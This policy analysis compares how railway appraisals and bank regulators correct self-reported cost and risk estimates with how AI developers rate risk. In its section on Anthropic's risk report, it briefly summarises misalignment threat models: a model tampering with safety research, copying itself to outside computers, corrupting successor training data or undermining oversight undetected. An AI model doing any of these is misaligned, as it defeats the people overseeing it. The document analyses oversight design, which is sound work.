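The ministry calculates that if it had known the current costs in 2020, the benefit-cost ratio would have been 0.3 to 0.4. Yet in 2026 it put the ratio for finishing the line at 1.5 to 6.4. The National Audit Office confirms that the ministry followed Treasury guidance in calculating the second range.

The two ratios differ so much because the second excludes money already spent and counts the avoided cost of cancelling as a benefit. Suppose a railway will bring benefits of £60 million and cost £100 million, of which the government has spent £50 million. The whole railway has a ratio of 0.6, so the government should not have started it. But suppose abandoning it would cost £20 million, because the government would have to make the site safe and restore the land. Finishing it would cost another £50 million, bring the £60 million of benefits and avoid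 the £20 million cost of abandoning it. The ratio for finishing is therefore 1.6, so the government should continue.

The government had spent £46.8 billion on HS2 by March 2026, including money for the northern extension it cancelled in 2023. Alexander told Parliament that cancelling the rest could cost as much as completing it. That is a sound reason to continue if the estimates are right, but the same reasoning rewards anyone who starts construction before the true cost is known, as Joe Cahill did with the Sydney Opera House. A correction is most likely to change the decision if it is made before the first large contracts are signed.

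### How often do ministers approve poor value?

HS2 is not typical of the projects British ministers approve. The Department for Transport has published the share of newly approved spending in each value-for-money category, where "poor" means that costs exceed benefits and "high" means that benefits are at least twice the costs. In 2017, according to its *Value for money indicator 2017*, 1% of spending was poor value, 2% was low and 78% was high or very high. The *Value for money indicator 2018* shows none in the two lowest categories, 43% in medium and 57% in high.

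These figures suggest that ministers rarely knowingly approve poor-value transport projects, but they can't show that corrections are the reason. The figures leave out projects ministers rejected, and some sponsors may have adjusted their estimates to reach a better category. The Department for Transport's *DfT value for money indicator* also measures the value officials expected at approval, not the value projects delivered.

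The published series ends in 2019, the year before ministers approved the main work on HS2. The 11 approved projects in the 2017 figures cost £672 million in total. If HS2 had been approved in 2017 at £35 billion and rated as low value, about 98% of approved spending that year would have been low value. Ministers could therefore follow the appraisal for almost every project and still spend most of the money on one rated as low value.

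Swedish evidence suggests that appraisals influence officials more than politicians. Andersson, Hultkrantz and colleagues (2018) report that projects with a higher net value relative to their cost are more likely to enter the investment plan that the transport agency proposes. But a project's rate of return was not correlated with its chance of being in the final programme, which politicians decide. Planners seem to trim the cost of weaker projects when they know an appraisal is coming, so a correction could improve a project's design without stopping it.

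Thureson and Eliasson (2016), in *Does uncertainty make cost-benefit analyses pointless?*, concluded that appraisals separate good projects from bad ones fairly consistently, even when the inputs are uncertain. They calculated that reducing the uncertainty by 10% could add nearly €100 million to the benefits of a national infrastructure plan. The calculation assumes that governments choose projects on the basis of the appraisals, so better estimates are worth less where governments choose on other grounds.

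### Informing a decision or binding it

In Britain, the uplift informs ministers' decisions but doesn't bind them. If it lowers a railway's benefit-cost ratio from 1.2 to 0.8, ministers may have to defend the project on other grounds, but they can still build it. Under a binding minimum ratio of 1, the same uplift would stop the railway unless the sponsor changed the design or the estimate.

A pass mark, such as the requirement that the bypass return twice its cost, also gives sponsors more reason to adjust their estimates than a discretionary decision does. The incentive is greatest for projects just below the pass mark, where a slightly lower estimate of a tunnel's cost or a slightly higher passenger forecast would be enough.

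Parra López looked for this kind of manipulation at the development banks and found no sign of it. If appraisers had inflated weak projects to get them approved, those projects should later have fallen short of their forecasts. Instead, projects forecast to earn less than two percentage points above the required return did better than forecast on average, and the largest shortfalls were mostly among projects with very high forecasts. Random error would also produce this pattern, because an unusually low forecast is more likely to be too low and an unusually high one too high, so it could hide modest inflation of the forecasts. The finding also may not apply under the British rules, because at the banks the government that wants the road doesn't write the estimate that has to pass.

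An AI developer that weighs its own risk estimate against the benefits of releasing a model is in the same position as the British ministers, except that it also wrote the estimate. Tying the corrected estimate to a fixed limit would make the correction harder to ignore, but would also give the developer more reason to start with a lower estimate.

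## What happened when bank regulators corrected firms' own risk models?

Bank regulators are closer to the case of AI developers than transport ministries are, because they correct private companies' estimates of risk, while transport ministries mostly correct public bodies' estimates of cost. A bank has to fund part of its business with its shareholders' money, called capital, so that shareholders absorb the losses when its investments go wrong. Capital usually costs a bank more than borrowed money, so banks prefer to hold less of it. Since the late 1990s regulators have let large banks use their own models to calculate some of the capital they must hold, so a bank whose model underestimates risk can hold less.

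The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets international standards, which its members turn into national law. The committee has used two kinds of correction. For losses on trading, supervisors compare each bank's predictions with its results and raise its capital requirement if the bank is wrong too often. More recently, the committee has limited how far a bank's models can reduce its total capital requirement below the result of a standard formula.

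### Value at risk

A bank's value at risk is the loss it expects not to exceed over a given period, with a given probability. If a bank reports a one-day value at risk of $10 million at 99% confidence, it expects to lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in 100. A day with a larger loss is called a breach. Value at risk does not measure how large the loss will be on such a day, which could be $11 million or $1 billion.

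A bank that takes more risk should report a higher value at risk, but it should not have more breaches. The number of breaches therefore measures how accurate a bank's reports are, not how risky its trading is.

### The Basel backtest

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision set out its test in *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). Every quarter, the bank counts its breaches over the past 12 months. A year has about 250 trading days, so a bank with an accurate model will have 2.5 breaches on average.

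Under the 1996 rule, a bank calculated the ten-day value at risk of its trading and held at least three times that amount in capital. That multiplier rose in steps from the fifth breach and reached its maximum of 4 at the tenth.

Suppose a bank's one-day value at risk stays at $10 million. Banks typically multiply this by the square root of ten to get a ten-day figure, here $31.6 million, because good and bad days partly cancel out. With four breaches or fewer, the bank must hold three times the ten-day figure in capital, or $95 million. With seven breaches, it must hold 3.65 times the ten-day figure, or $115 million.

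| Breaches in 250 days | Multiplier | Capital required in the example | Chance that an accurate model has at least this many breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 3.00 | $95 million | – |
| 5 | 3.40 | $108 million | 10.8% |
| 6 | 3.50 | $111 million | 4.1% |
| 7 | 3.65 | $115 million | 1.4% |
| 8 | 3.75 | $119 million | 0.4% |
| 9 | 3.85 | $122 million | 0.1% |
| 10 or more | 4.00 | $126 million | less than 0.1% |

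The increases work like the uplifts in project appraisal, except that they are based on the bank's own past errors instead of those of similar banks. Five breaches in 250 days mean the reported figure covered 98% of days instead of 99%. If daily results follow a normal distribution, the figure needed to be about 14% higher to cover 99%, and raising the multiplier of 3 by 14% adds roughly 0.4. The same calculation for ten breaches gives a multiplier of about 4.

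The rule makes no further correction after the tenth breach. UBS, a Swiss bank, had 25 breaches in its worst quarter between 2002 and 2013. Even if it had none in the rest of that year, the calculation would call for a multiplier of about 5.4.

The committee used steps instead of a single pass mark because the test often gives the wrong result. About one accurate model in nine has five or more breaches in a year by chance. A model that covers only 98% of days, and so has twice as many breaches on average as it should, still has four or fewer in a year 44% of the time.

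Supervisors therefore raise a bank's multiplier after five to nine breaches unless the bank can show that its model is sound. After ten or more, the increase is meant to be automatic. The committee allowed an exception for a sudden change in how markets behave, but only in the most extraordinary circumstances.

Banks can also pass the test with a poor model if they count the wrong profits. Suppose the bank in the example earns $2 million a day in fees. If its investments lose $11 million in a day, its overall loss is $9 million, and it records no breach. The committee warned about this in 1996 but left supervisors to decide how much weight to give each measure of profit. Frésard, Pérignon and Wilhelmsson (2010) found that most banks included fees and revenue from trading during the day. They also found that this can lead supervisors to accept flawed models and can significantly reduce the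 capital that banks need.

The multipliers have changed since 1996, but under the current standard published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), supervisors still base their response on the number of breaches over 250 trading days.

### Banks that overstated their risk

Early studies showed banks overstating their risk, whereas regulators had feared they would understate it. Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, compared the daily Value-at-Risk reported by Canada's six largest commercial banks with their daily results. Over 7,354 trading days, losses should have exceeded the reported figure about 74 times, but did so only twice.

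Chance cannot explain a gap that large. Pérignon and colleagues estimated that the banks overstated their risk by between 19% and 79%, partly because they were extremely cautious and partly because of how they added up risks. If two trading desks each have a value at risk of $10 million and their results are unrelated, the combined figure is about $14 million, because the desks seldom have large losses on the same day. A bank that adds the two figures reports $20 million, which is 41% too high. Fees may also have hidden some breaches.

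The Basel rule could not correct these overestimates, because the multiplier never falls below 3. A bank that overstates its risk just holds more capital than it needs, and some banks may accept this to avoid the scrutiny that follows a run of breaches. The Canadian results also show that a regulator can't assume private companies will always underestimate their risk. A standard upward correction would have made these banks' estimates less accurate.

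### Underreporting when capital is short

The overstatement did not last through the financial crisis. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, studied 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. With about 63 trading days in a quarter, each bank should have had 0.63 breaches per quarter. The average was 0.54, which looks like good calibration, but it combines three very different periods:

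| Period | Average breaches per bank per quarter |
|---|---|
| Expected from an accurate model | 0.63 |
| 2002–2006 | 0.09 |
| 2007–2009 | 1.52 |
| 2010–2013 | 0.15 |

Markets became much more volatile in 2007, so even banks that reported their risk honestly would have had more breaches. To look for deliberate underreporting, Begley and colleagues tested whether breaches rose after a bank's own capital fell. They compared each bank with its usual record and with other banks in the same quarter. When a bank's capital was one standard deviation lower, it had 1.17 more breaches in the following quarter, about twice the overall average. They estimate that such a bank was understating its value at risk by roughly 20%.

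A bank that is short of capital has a good reason to underreport its risk, because the saving is immediate and the penalty comes later. Suppose the bank in the example reports $8 million instead of the true $10 million. Its requirement falls from $95 million to $76 million. If its daily results are normally distributed, it will have about eight breaches over the next year, which raises its multiplier to 3.75 and its requirement back to $95 million, the same as if it had reported the true figure. The multiplier corrects the future requirement but doesn't recover the year's saving, so the main deterrent is the supervisor's extra attention. If markets stay calm, the bank may never have enough breaches to be caught.

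The evidence that banks did this on purpose is suggestive but not conclusive. The banks that lost the most capital in the crisis may also have owned the investments whose risks changed the most. Begley and colleagues reduced this concern by showing that the link remained when they left out 2007, the year the models had had the least time to adjust, and when they allowed for each bank's earlier breaches. But when they left out the whole crisis, from mid-2007 to the end of 2009, they could no longer distinguish the link from zero in the same kind of comparison.

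Begley and colleagues also looked at banks near the point where the multiplier starts to rise. A bank that already expects to cross it has less to lose from another breach. Banks with four to eight breaches in the previous three quarters averaged 2.38 breaches in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for banks with three or fewer. A persistently bad model would also produce breaches in both periods, which is why the Basel rule treats past breaches as a warning. They found no similar jump when they moved the dividing line, which favours their explanation, but the higher group had only 24 observations.

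### German loans

The clearest evidence that models became less accurate when they determined capital requirements comes from lending. From 2007, under the Basel II rules, large German banks could use their own estimates of each borrower's probability of default to calculate how much capital a loan required. Supervisors had to approve the models for one group of loans at a time, so for several years a bank's estimates affected the capital requirements for some of its loans but not others.

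*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) used this gradual introduction to study 45 banks from 2008 to 2012. Where the estimates determined the requirement, the banks predicted that an average of 1.8% of loans would default within a year, but the actual rate was between 2.1% and 3.0% in every year. Where the estimates did not affect the requirement, predicted defaults were close to the actual rate in 2008 and slightly above it afterwards.

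The two groups of loans might have differed in other ways, so Behn and colleagues also looked at companies that borrowed from more than one bank. Each bank estimated the chance that the same company would default in the next year. The estimates were 22% to 29% lower where they affected the bank's capital requirement. For a typical borrower, the lower estimates reduced the requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%. The gap in estimates remained when the researchers allowed for differences between banks in each year.

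The banks seem to have had some idea of the real risk, because they charged an average interest rate of 8.8% on the loans with the lower risk estimates and 7.9% on the others. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of borrowers, because Behn and colleagues had to calculate the rates from companies' accounts and repayments and could do so for only a small share of the loans.

When an existing loan moved to the new system, the bank did not significantly lower its risk estimate. The underestimation was greater for loans made in the year after the reform than for those made in the year before, which suggests that banks started to lend more to borrowers whose risk their models understated. Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud, and such a change can happen without anybody altering a number. If a model underestimates the risk of property companies, for example, loans to them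 will require unusually little capital, and the bank will make more of them.

The approved models ranked borrowers by risk of default more accurately than models still awaiting approval, but they set the overall level of risk too low. An uplift can correct this kind of error, although the size of the uplift would have to change as the banks' lending changed.

Predicted defaults were too low in all five years, even though supervisors examined each model before approving it and banks had to check their models every year and adjust them if defaults did not match the estimates. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have increased the capital required for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

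### A floor under the models

Regulators were also concerned that different banks' models gave very different risk estimates. In a 2013 exercise described in *Do Not Blame Basel* (Arnal and Lannoo, 2026), the Basel Committee asked 32 international banks to assess the same hypothetical loans. For a bank with a capital ratio of 10%, the choice of model could move the reported ratio by up to two percentage points in either direction.

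The committee responded in 2017 by agreeing on an output floor. Banks calculate their capital requirements from risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more. For example, a €100 loan with a weight of 50% adds €50. Under the floor, a bank's total must be at least 72.5% of what it would be under the standard formula, in which regulators set the weights.

In the committee's example, a bank's models give a total of 76, while the standard formula gives 140. The floor is 72.5% of 140, so the bank has to use 101.5. If it must hold capital equal to 8% of the total, its requirement rises from 6.1 to 8.1. Under the standard formula alone, it would be 11.2.

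Regulators can apply a floor without knowing how wrong a bank's model is. This helps when outcomes are rare, but it makes the correction crude. A bank whose correct figure is 76 has to hold too much capital, while one whose correct figure is 130 can still report 101.5 and hold too little. A bank already at the floor gains nothing from a model that shows lower risk, so it has less reason to underreport risk but also less reason to improve the model.

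The floor is still being introduced, and its future is in dispute:

- **European Union.** The floor started at 50% in 2025, is 55% in 2026 and is due to reach 72.5% in 2030. Some temporary concessions last until 2032 and could be extended. At 55%, the floor in the committee's example would be 77, so the bank would barely notice it.
- **Britain.** The final rules take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel 3* (2026), a record of discussions among regulators and financial firms. The floor is due to apply in full by 2030.
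- **United States.** In March 2026 regulators proposed removing most internal models for credit and operational risk from the requirements, which would leave little for a general floor to limit. The Federal Reserve plans to complete the rules by the end of the year, according to 中财网's *美联储放宽大型银行资本规则 银行业获重大胜利* (2026), a Chinese news report, which puts the resulting cut in capital requirements at about 5%.
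- **Other members.** By October 2025 nearly all members of the Basel Committee had adopted the floor, and Asian countries were among the first.

The French supervisor wants permanent changes that would reduce the effect of the EU's output floor, while Finnish and Dutch supervisors are resisting them (Wilkes, 2026, *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU's output floor*). The French authority's deputy head argues that reviews of banks' models have already dealt with differences between the models (Alexander, 2026, *Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms*).

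The European Central Bank's review, which ran from 2016 to 2021, produced more than 5,000 findings and increased risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or 12% for the models it examined. Arnal and Lannoo, who oppose weakening the floor, reply that large differences remained after the review. The German evidence gives some support to keeping a floor as well as reviews, since supervisors had approved the models that underestimated defaults. But that evidence ends in 2012, before the European review began, so it can't show how accurate the models are now.

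### What carries over to AI

The evidence on incentives is the most applicable to AI, because AI developers also estimate their own risk. In the German data, risk estimates were lowest where a low estimate saved the bank capital, even with a supervisor's approval. A developer whose estimate determines whether it can release a model would probably face similar pressure, though the banking studies can't show how large the effect would be. The Canadian banks show why regulators should first check whether estimates are too high or too low before correcting them.

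The backtest itself is much harder to transfer, because it relies on a new result every trading day. An AI developer might make only 20 checkable predictions a year, each with 99% confidence. If it is right 99% of the time, it has an 82% chance of getting all 20 right, but if it is right only 95% of the time, and so wrong five times as often as it claims, it still has a 36% chance of doing so. Predictions made with less confidence would reveal errors sooner, but they would be further removed from the rare events that safety frameworks are meant to prevent.

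Setting a floor takes fewer observed outcomes than setting a multiplier, but it requires a standard formula. Bank regulators can set risk weights for mortgages and company loans because many such loans have defaulted. Regulators have no comparable record of catastrophes caused by AI from which to set a multiplier or floor for developers.

The backtest gave little warning of the losses in 2008, even with thousands of daily results. At the end of 2006, a supervisor looking at the previous five years would have seen about one-seventh of the expected number of breaches and could have concluded that banks were too cautious. The test also counts a loss as one breach whether it is just above the reported figure or 100 times larger, although supervisors may consider its size when deciding how to respond. An AI developer could similarly build a good record on routine predictions while badly underestimating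 the chance of a catastrophe.

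## How do AI developers estimate and report risk now?

The corrections used for railways and banks are applied to a number, such as an estimated cost or a possible loss. AI developers measure a good deal about their models, but they usually state the final risk in words. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from its models acting against its intentions as "low". A percentage correction, such as adding 57% to an estimate of £300 million, cannot be applied to a rating like this.

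Anthropic's safety framework scored highest of the twelve that researchers graded in 2025, so its procedure is a reasonable place to look for the best current practice.

### From test results to a rating

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which has been in force since July 2026. For each threat, the company describes what its models can do, how they behave and which safeguards it uses, then analyses the remaining risk.

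The latest edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), is 186 pages long and describes the company's models as of 15 July. It covers three threats: misalignment, such as a model tampering with the company's safety research; the automation of AI research, which could speed up progress dangerously; and chemical and biological weapons.

The early steps produce numbers. Anthropic considers its threshold for automated research crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. It also considers the threshold crossed if two years' worth of AI progress happens in one, probably because of automation, and progress seems likely to keep accelerating. If a normal year multiplies a measure of progress by 9, a year at double speed multiplies it by 81.

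One of the tests uses problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, the company measures the share of these problems whose cause a model can find, excluding those that an earlier model solved reliably. Claude Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic doesn't plan to release, scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would indicate a model that could fully replace its researchers.

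Anthropic then rated the risk from automated research as "low", with less confidence than before. The company's experts use judgment rather than a formula to get from the 62.8% score to a rating. They weigh the score alongside interviews, trends in overall capability and their own experience, much as a Treasury appraiser judges how well a project team has managed a risk.

The misalignment assessment is more formal. Anthropic breaks the risk into parts and treats each part as a product:

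risk = chance that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

An analysis on the forum LessWrong, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, collects the ratings that Anthropic gives these factors:

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm if it exists | Share of harm not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | High | Low | Low |
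| Unknown, severe and present in many situations | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe and present only in particular situations | Low (combined with harm) | Low (combined with chance) | Low |

Anthropic analyses eight ways misalignment could lead to catastrophe, such as a model copying itself to outside computers or corrupting the data used to train its successors. It then considers harm by any other route and harm from misalignment that somebody creates on purpose, and rates both risks as low.

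The overall risk can't be lower than its largest part, so it can't be "very low" if the risk from deliberate misalignment is "low". According to thezvi, Anthropic reached "low" differently. It wrote that its case would probably still support "very low", but it chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Choosing the higher rating corrects for possible error, as an uplift does, except that the estimator chose the size of the correction.

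Much of the argument depends on the claim that the models probably cannot undermine Anthropic's oversight without leaving evidence. If they cannot, finding no sign of severe misalignment is good evidence that there is none. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one did.

The Edinburgh tram's risk allowance had the same weakness, because it was valid only if the contracts worked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 if the models can't evade oversight and 1 in 20 if they can. If Anthropic is 95% sure that they can't, the overall chance is about 1 in 290, and nearly three-quarters of it comes from the 5% chance that they can. A reader who saw only the analysis that assumes they can't would think the risk was 1 in 1,000, less than a third of the overall figure.

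### How low is "low"?

Anthropic's policy doesn't define its risk ratings numerically, and thezvi found no strict definition of "very low", "low" or "medium" in the August report. Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low, but higher than for previous models. A reader can tell that the estimated risk rose, but not whether it rose by 10% or tenfold.

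Combining verbal ratings makes the problem worse. Suppose a catastrophe requires two things to go wrong, and each has a "low" probability. If "low" means 1 in 10, the combined probability is 1 in 100. If it means 1 in 100, the combined probability is 1 in 10,000. Two people could agree on both ratings and still disagree about the result by a factor of 100.

Anthropic comes closest to a numerical estimate for new kinds of biological weapon. As thezvi recounts, it gives ranges for three steps:

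- a 1% to 10% chance that any one threat actor, such as a hostile state, tries to develop a weapon much worse than COVID-19
- a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt succeeds
- a 5% to 20% chance per decade that somebody then uses or accidentally releases the weapon.

Multiplying the low ends gives 1 in 200,000 per threat actor, and multiplying the high ends gives 1 in 500. Anthropic cites totals ten times larger, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is what ten threat actors would give.

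The top of that range is 400 times the bottom, so an error as large as those in British railway budgets would hardly be visible within it. Anthropic notes that a 1% annual chance of another event as bad as COVID-19 could mean expected damage of hundreds of billions of dollars, and it thinks a new weapon could do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19. If the weapon did ten times as much, the expected damage would be about twice that of the COVID-19 example at the top of the range (0.2% a year) and about 0.5% of it at the bottom.

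These figures describe the threat in general. To calculate the residual risk from Claude, a reader would also need to know how much the model raises each probability and how much of the increase the safeguards prevent. Anthropic describes the biological risk from its own models in words, as low but not negligible.

The last step is to weigh the risk against the benefits. Anthropic concludes that its continued development of AI passes a cost-benefit test. The benefits it lists include its alignment research, its support for some safety laws, its publication of information about risk, and its decision to delay the general release of a model with strong hacking abilities. It doesn't express these benefits and the risks in a common unit, so nobody can calculate how wrong its risk estimate for Claude would have to be to change its decision. For HS2, anyone could use the benefit-cost ratio to calculate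 how large a rise in costs would cancel the net benefit.

### Who approves the estimate, and who checks it later?

Anthropic's own experts draft the risk report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can proceed. After deciding, they tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can appoint directors. The board and the trust have to approve the report only if the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk other developers already create.

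The policy requires outside review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version leaves out so much that an outside researcher couldn't judge its conclusions. The trust can also ask for a review, though it had not done so for the August report.

METR reviewed two of the report's sections anyway. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also drew on extensive unpublished data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but disagreed about how close they were to a threshold. It published the second review on 5 November,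 almost four months after the date the report describes.

Outsiders have also begun to make their own assessments. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. This exercise is closer to the Norwegian system, in which outside consultants prepare a separate cost estimate, but it was a pilot and the companies took part voluntarily.

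About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The company specifies that this check covers procedure, not substantive outcomes, so the reviewer could confirm that the right people had signed each report on time without assessing the quality of its estimates.

Each new risk report has to look back at the period since the last one. Anthropic promises to cover:

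- safeguards that differed from what the previous report described, and what the difference meant for risk
- decisions to start using powerful models internally between reports, and whether those decisions still look reasonable
- changes to its published safety goals, and goals it missed.

The policy does not require the company to compare its earlier risk estimates with what happened. The company may revisit them voluntarily, as it did in August when it revised a rating from February.

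The goals are the nearest thing Anthropic has to resolved predictions. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding ways round its own biological-weapons safeguards, by 1 January 2027, at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. It said it had "moderate confidence" of succeeding. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early.

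This record has the date, forecast and result that a backtest needs, but no probability. If "moderate confidence" means 60%, Anthropic should achieve about six in ten such goals, and an outsider could eventually check whether it did. Without a number, both success and failure are consistent with the forecast. Goals are also a poor guide to how well a company estimates risk, because the company can work harder on a goal that is falling behind and, in this case, Anthropic itself judges whether it has met its goals.

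### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* addresses a narrower question than Anthropic's policy. OpenAI decides whether a model's capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement is "High" or "Critical". A model with High capability could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, while one with Critical capability could create new ways. An internal group of experts then advises on whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough, and the company's leaders decide.

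OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but it does not say what probability of such harm it would accept. A railway budget with the same gap would give the size of the worst overrun but not its probability.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is built around what the company calls critical capability levels. Company staff test for early signs that a model is approaching one. When a model reaches a level, they write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and the company's governance bodies decide whether the argument is good enough.

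| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company concludes | A verbal rating of the remaining risk | A capability category, and whether safeguards are sufficient | Whether a capability level is reached, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Numerical probability required | No | No | No |
| Who decides | Chief executive and responsible officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal group | Internal governance bodies |
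| Outside review | Compulsory in one situation | At the company's discretion | At the company's discretion |
| Past risk estimates scored | Not required | Not required | Not required |

The OpenAI and Google DeepMind conclusions are even harder to correct for bias than a rating, because the only alternative to "sufficient" is "insufficient". However, a claim that a model lacks a particular capability can be shown to be clearly wrong within months, which is almost never possible for a claim that risk is low.

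### The grading of twelve frameworks

In December 2025 the non-profit SaferAI published the most detailed comparison of these policies, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The paper grades twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives a reason for each of the 780 scores and usually quotes the policy.

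The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would score 54%.

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The ceilings, meaning the scores a company could reach by copying its competitors, are more informative than the medians. The ceiling is 75% for governance but only 39% for risk analysis, which includes estimating how large a risk is and deciding how much is acceptable. Better risk analysis practices mostly don't exist yet at any of the companies.

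Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, meaning the largest risk it would accept, stated as a probability and a severity. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. A risk tolerance serves the same purpose as the pass mark in project appraisal. Without one, nobody can judge whether a corrected estimate is too high, so a regulator that required developers to correct their estimates would probably need to require a stated tolerance as well.

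Stelling and colleagues graded what companies had promised in writing, not what they did or how well they did it, and they acknowledge that the scoring involves subjective judgement. They compared companies with an ideal framework that SaferAI's own staff had proposed, so a company that disagreed with SaferAI about method would score badly. The study came out before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and introduced risk reports, so the company might score differently today.

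### What the law requires

The European Union has the most specific requirements. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and they can show compliance by signing a code of practice. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it, and signatories give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office.

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk. The estimate can be a number, a verbal score such as "moderate", or a grid that combines "unlikely" with "high impact". Anthropic's estimate of "low" would be in an acceptable format.

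The Code also requires a safety margin when a company decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for the limits of the assessment, and the Code gives the historical accuracy of similar assessments as one example of what to consider. This is the closest any current rule comes to the British correction for optimism bias. Unlike the Treasury, the Commission hasn't published a record of past accuracy or a table of percentages. Each company sets its own margin and explains why it is large enough, but a company that has never checked an estimate against the outcome has no historical accuracy to report.

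Signatories must also estimate when they will build a model that passes the next risk tier they have defined. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution. These forecasts can be checked within a few years, unlike estimates of catastrophic risk, so the AI Office could start scoring them without any change to the Code.

California's SB 53 concentrates on disclosure. Large developers have to publish a framework and follow it. Stelling and colleagues report fines of up to $1 million per violation, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. Before releasing a new frontier model, a developer also has to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage but, like OpenAI's framework,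 doesn't specify an acceptable probability of such harm.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that a developer makes in good faith and that are reasonable in the circumstances. The rule therefore targets strategic misrepresentation rather than honest optimism, and an estimate can be lawful even if it is ten times too low.

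New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's approach. It gives oversight to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks, so the office's staff will have colleagues with experience of overseeing firms that model their own risk.

| Rule | Number required? | Past accuracy considered? | Outside review required? |
|---|---|---|---|
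| EU Code of Practice | No, a verbal score is enough | Yes, as one example of what a safety margin should reflect | Yes, outside evaluation of models, with exceptions |
| California, SB 53 | No | No | No, but developers must disclose any use of outside evaluators |
| New York, RAISE Act | No | No | No |

Congress has not passed a comparable federal law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer newsletter, December 2026) describes three main proposals, the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts. All three would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and the SAFE AI Act would also put government evaluators inside the companies. The bills would do more than existing law to separate the people who judge a model from the people who want to release it. Parra López credits this kind of separation for the development banks' accuracy.

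### Putting numbers on AI risk

Some researchers have tried to link test scores to quantities of harm. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Barrett, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI built nine models of different kinds of cyberattack. Each model divides an attack into steps and estimates how many attackers there are, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. The researchers then asked how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve hacking problems of a given difficulty.

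Suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt ten attacks a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected loss is $50 million a year. If AI lets each group attempt 15 attacks a year and raises the success rate to 8%, the expected loss rises to $120 million. AI therefore adds $70 million a year to the expected loss.

Finding the inputs is the difficult part. Nobody has measured how much a model with a given test score raises a criminal's success rate, so the SaferAI team asked experts, using the Delphi method. In this method, experts make estimates separately, see the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own estimates. The team also asked language models to play the part of experts, which is cheaper but adds another source of unknown error. A computer then draws values at random from the experts' ranges thousands of times, which produces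 a distribution of losses instead of a single figure.

The result looks like the distribution of overruns that Flyvbjerg produced for the British transport ministry, but it is based on experts' opinions about the future rather than on finished projects. It is closer to the Edinburgh tram team's own risk analysis, in which a correct calculation gave a falsely precise answer because the inputs were wrong. Its advantage over a word such as "low" is that readers can see the inputs and check some of them. If the experts expect 15 attacks per group and security firms later count 30, the modellers know which number to change and by how much.

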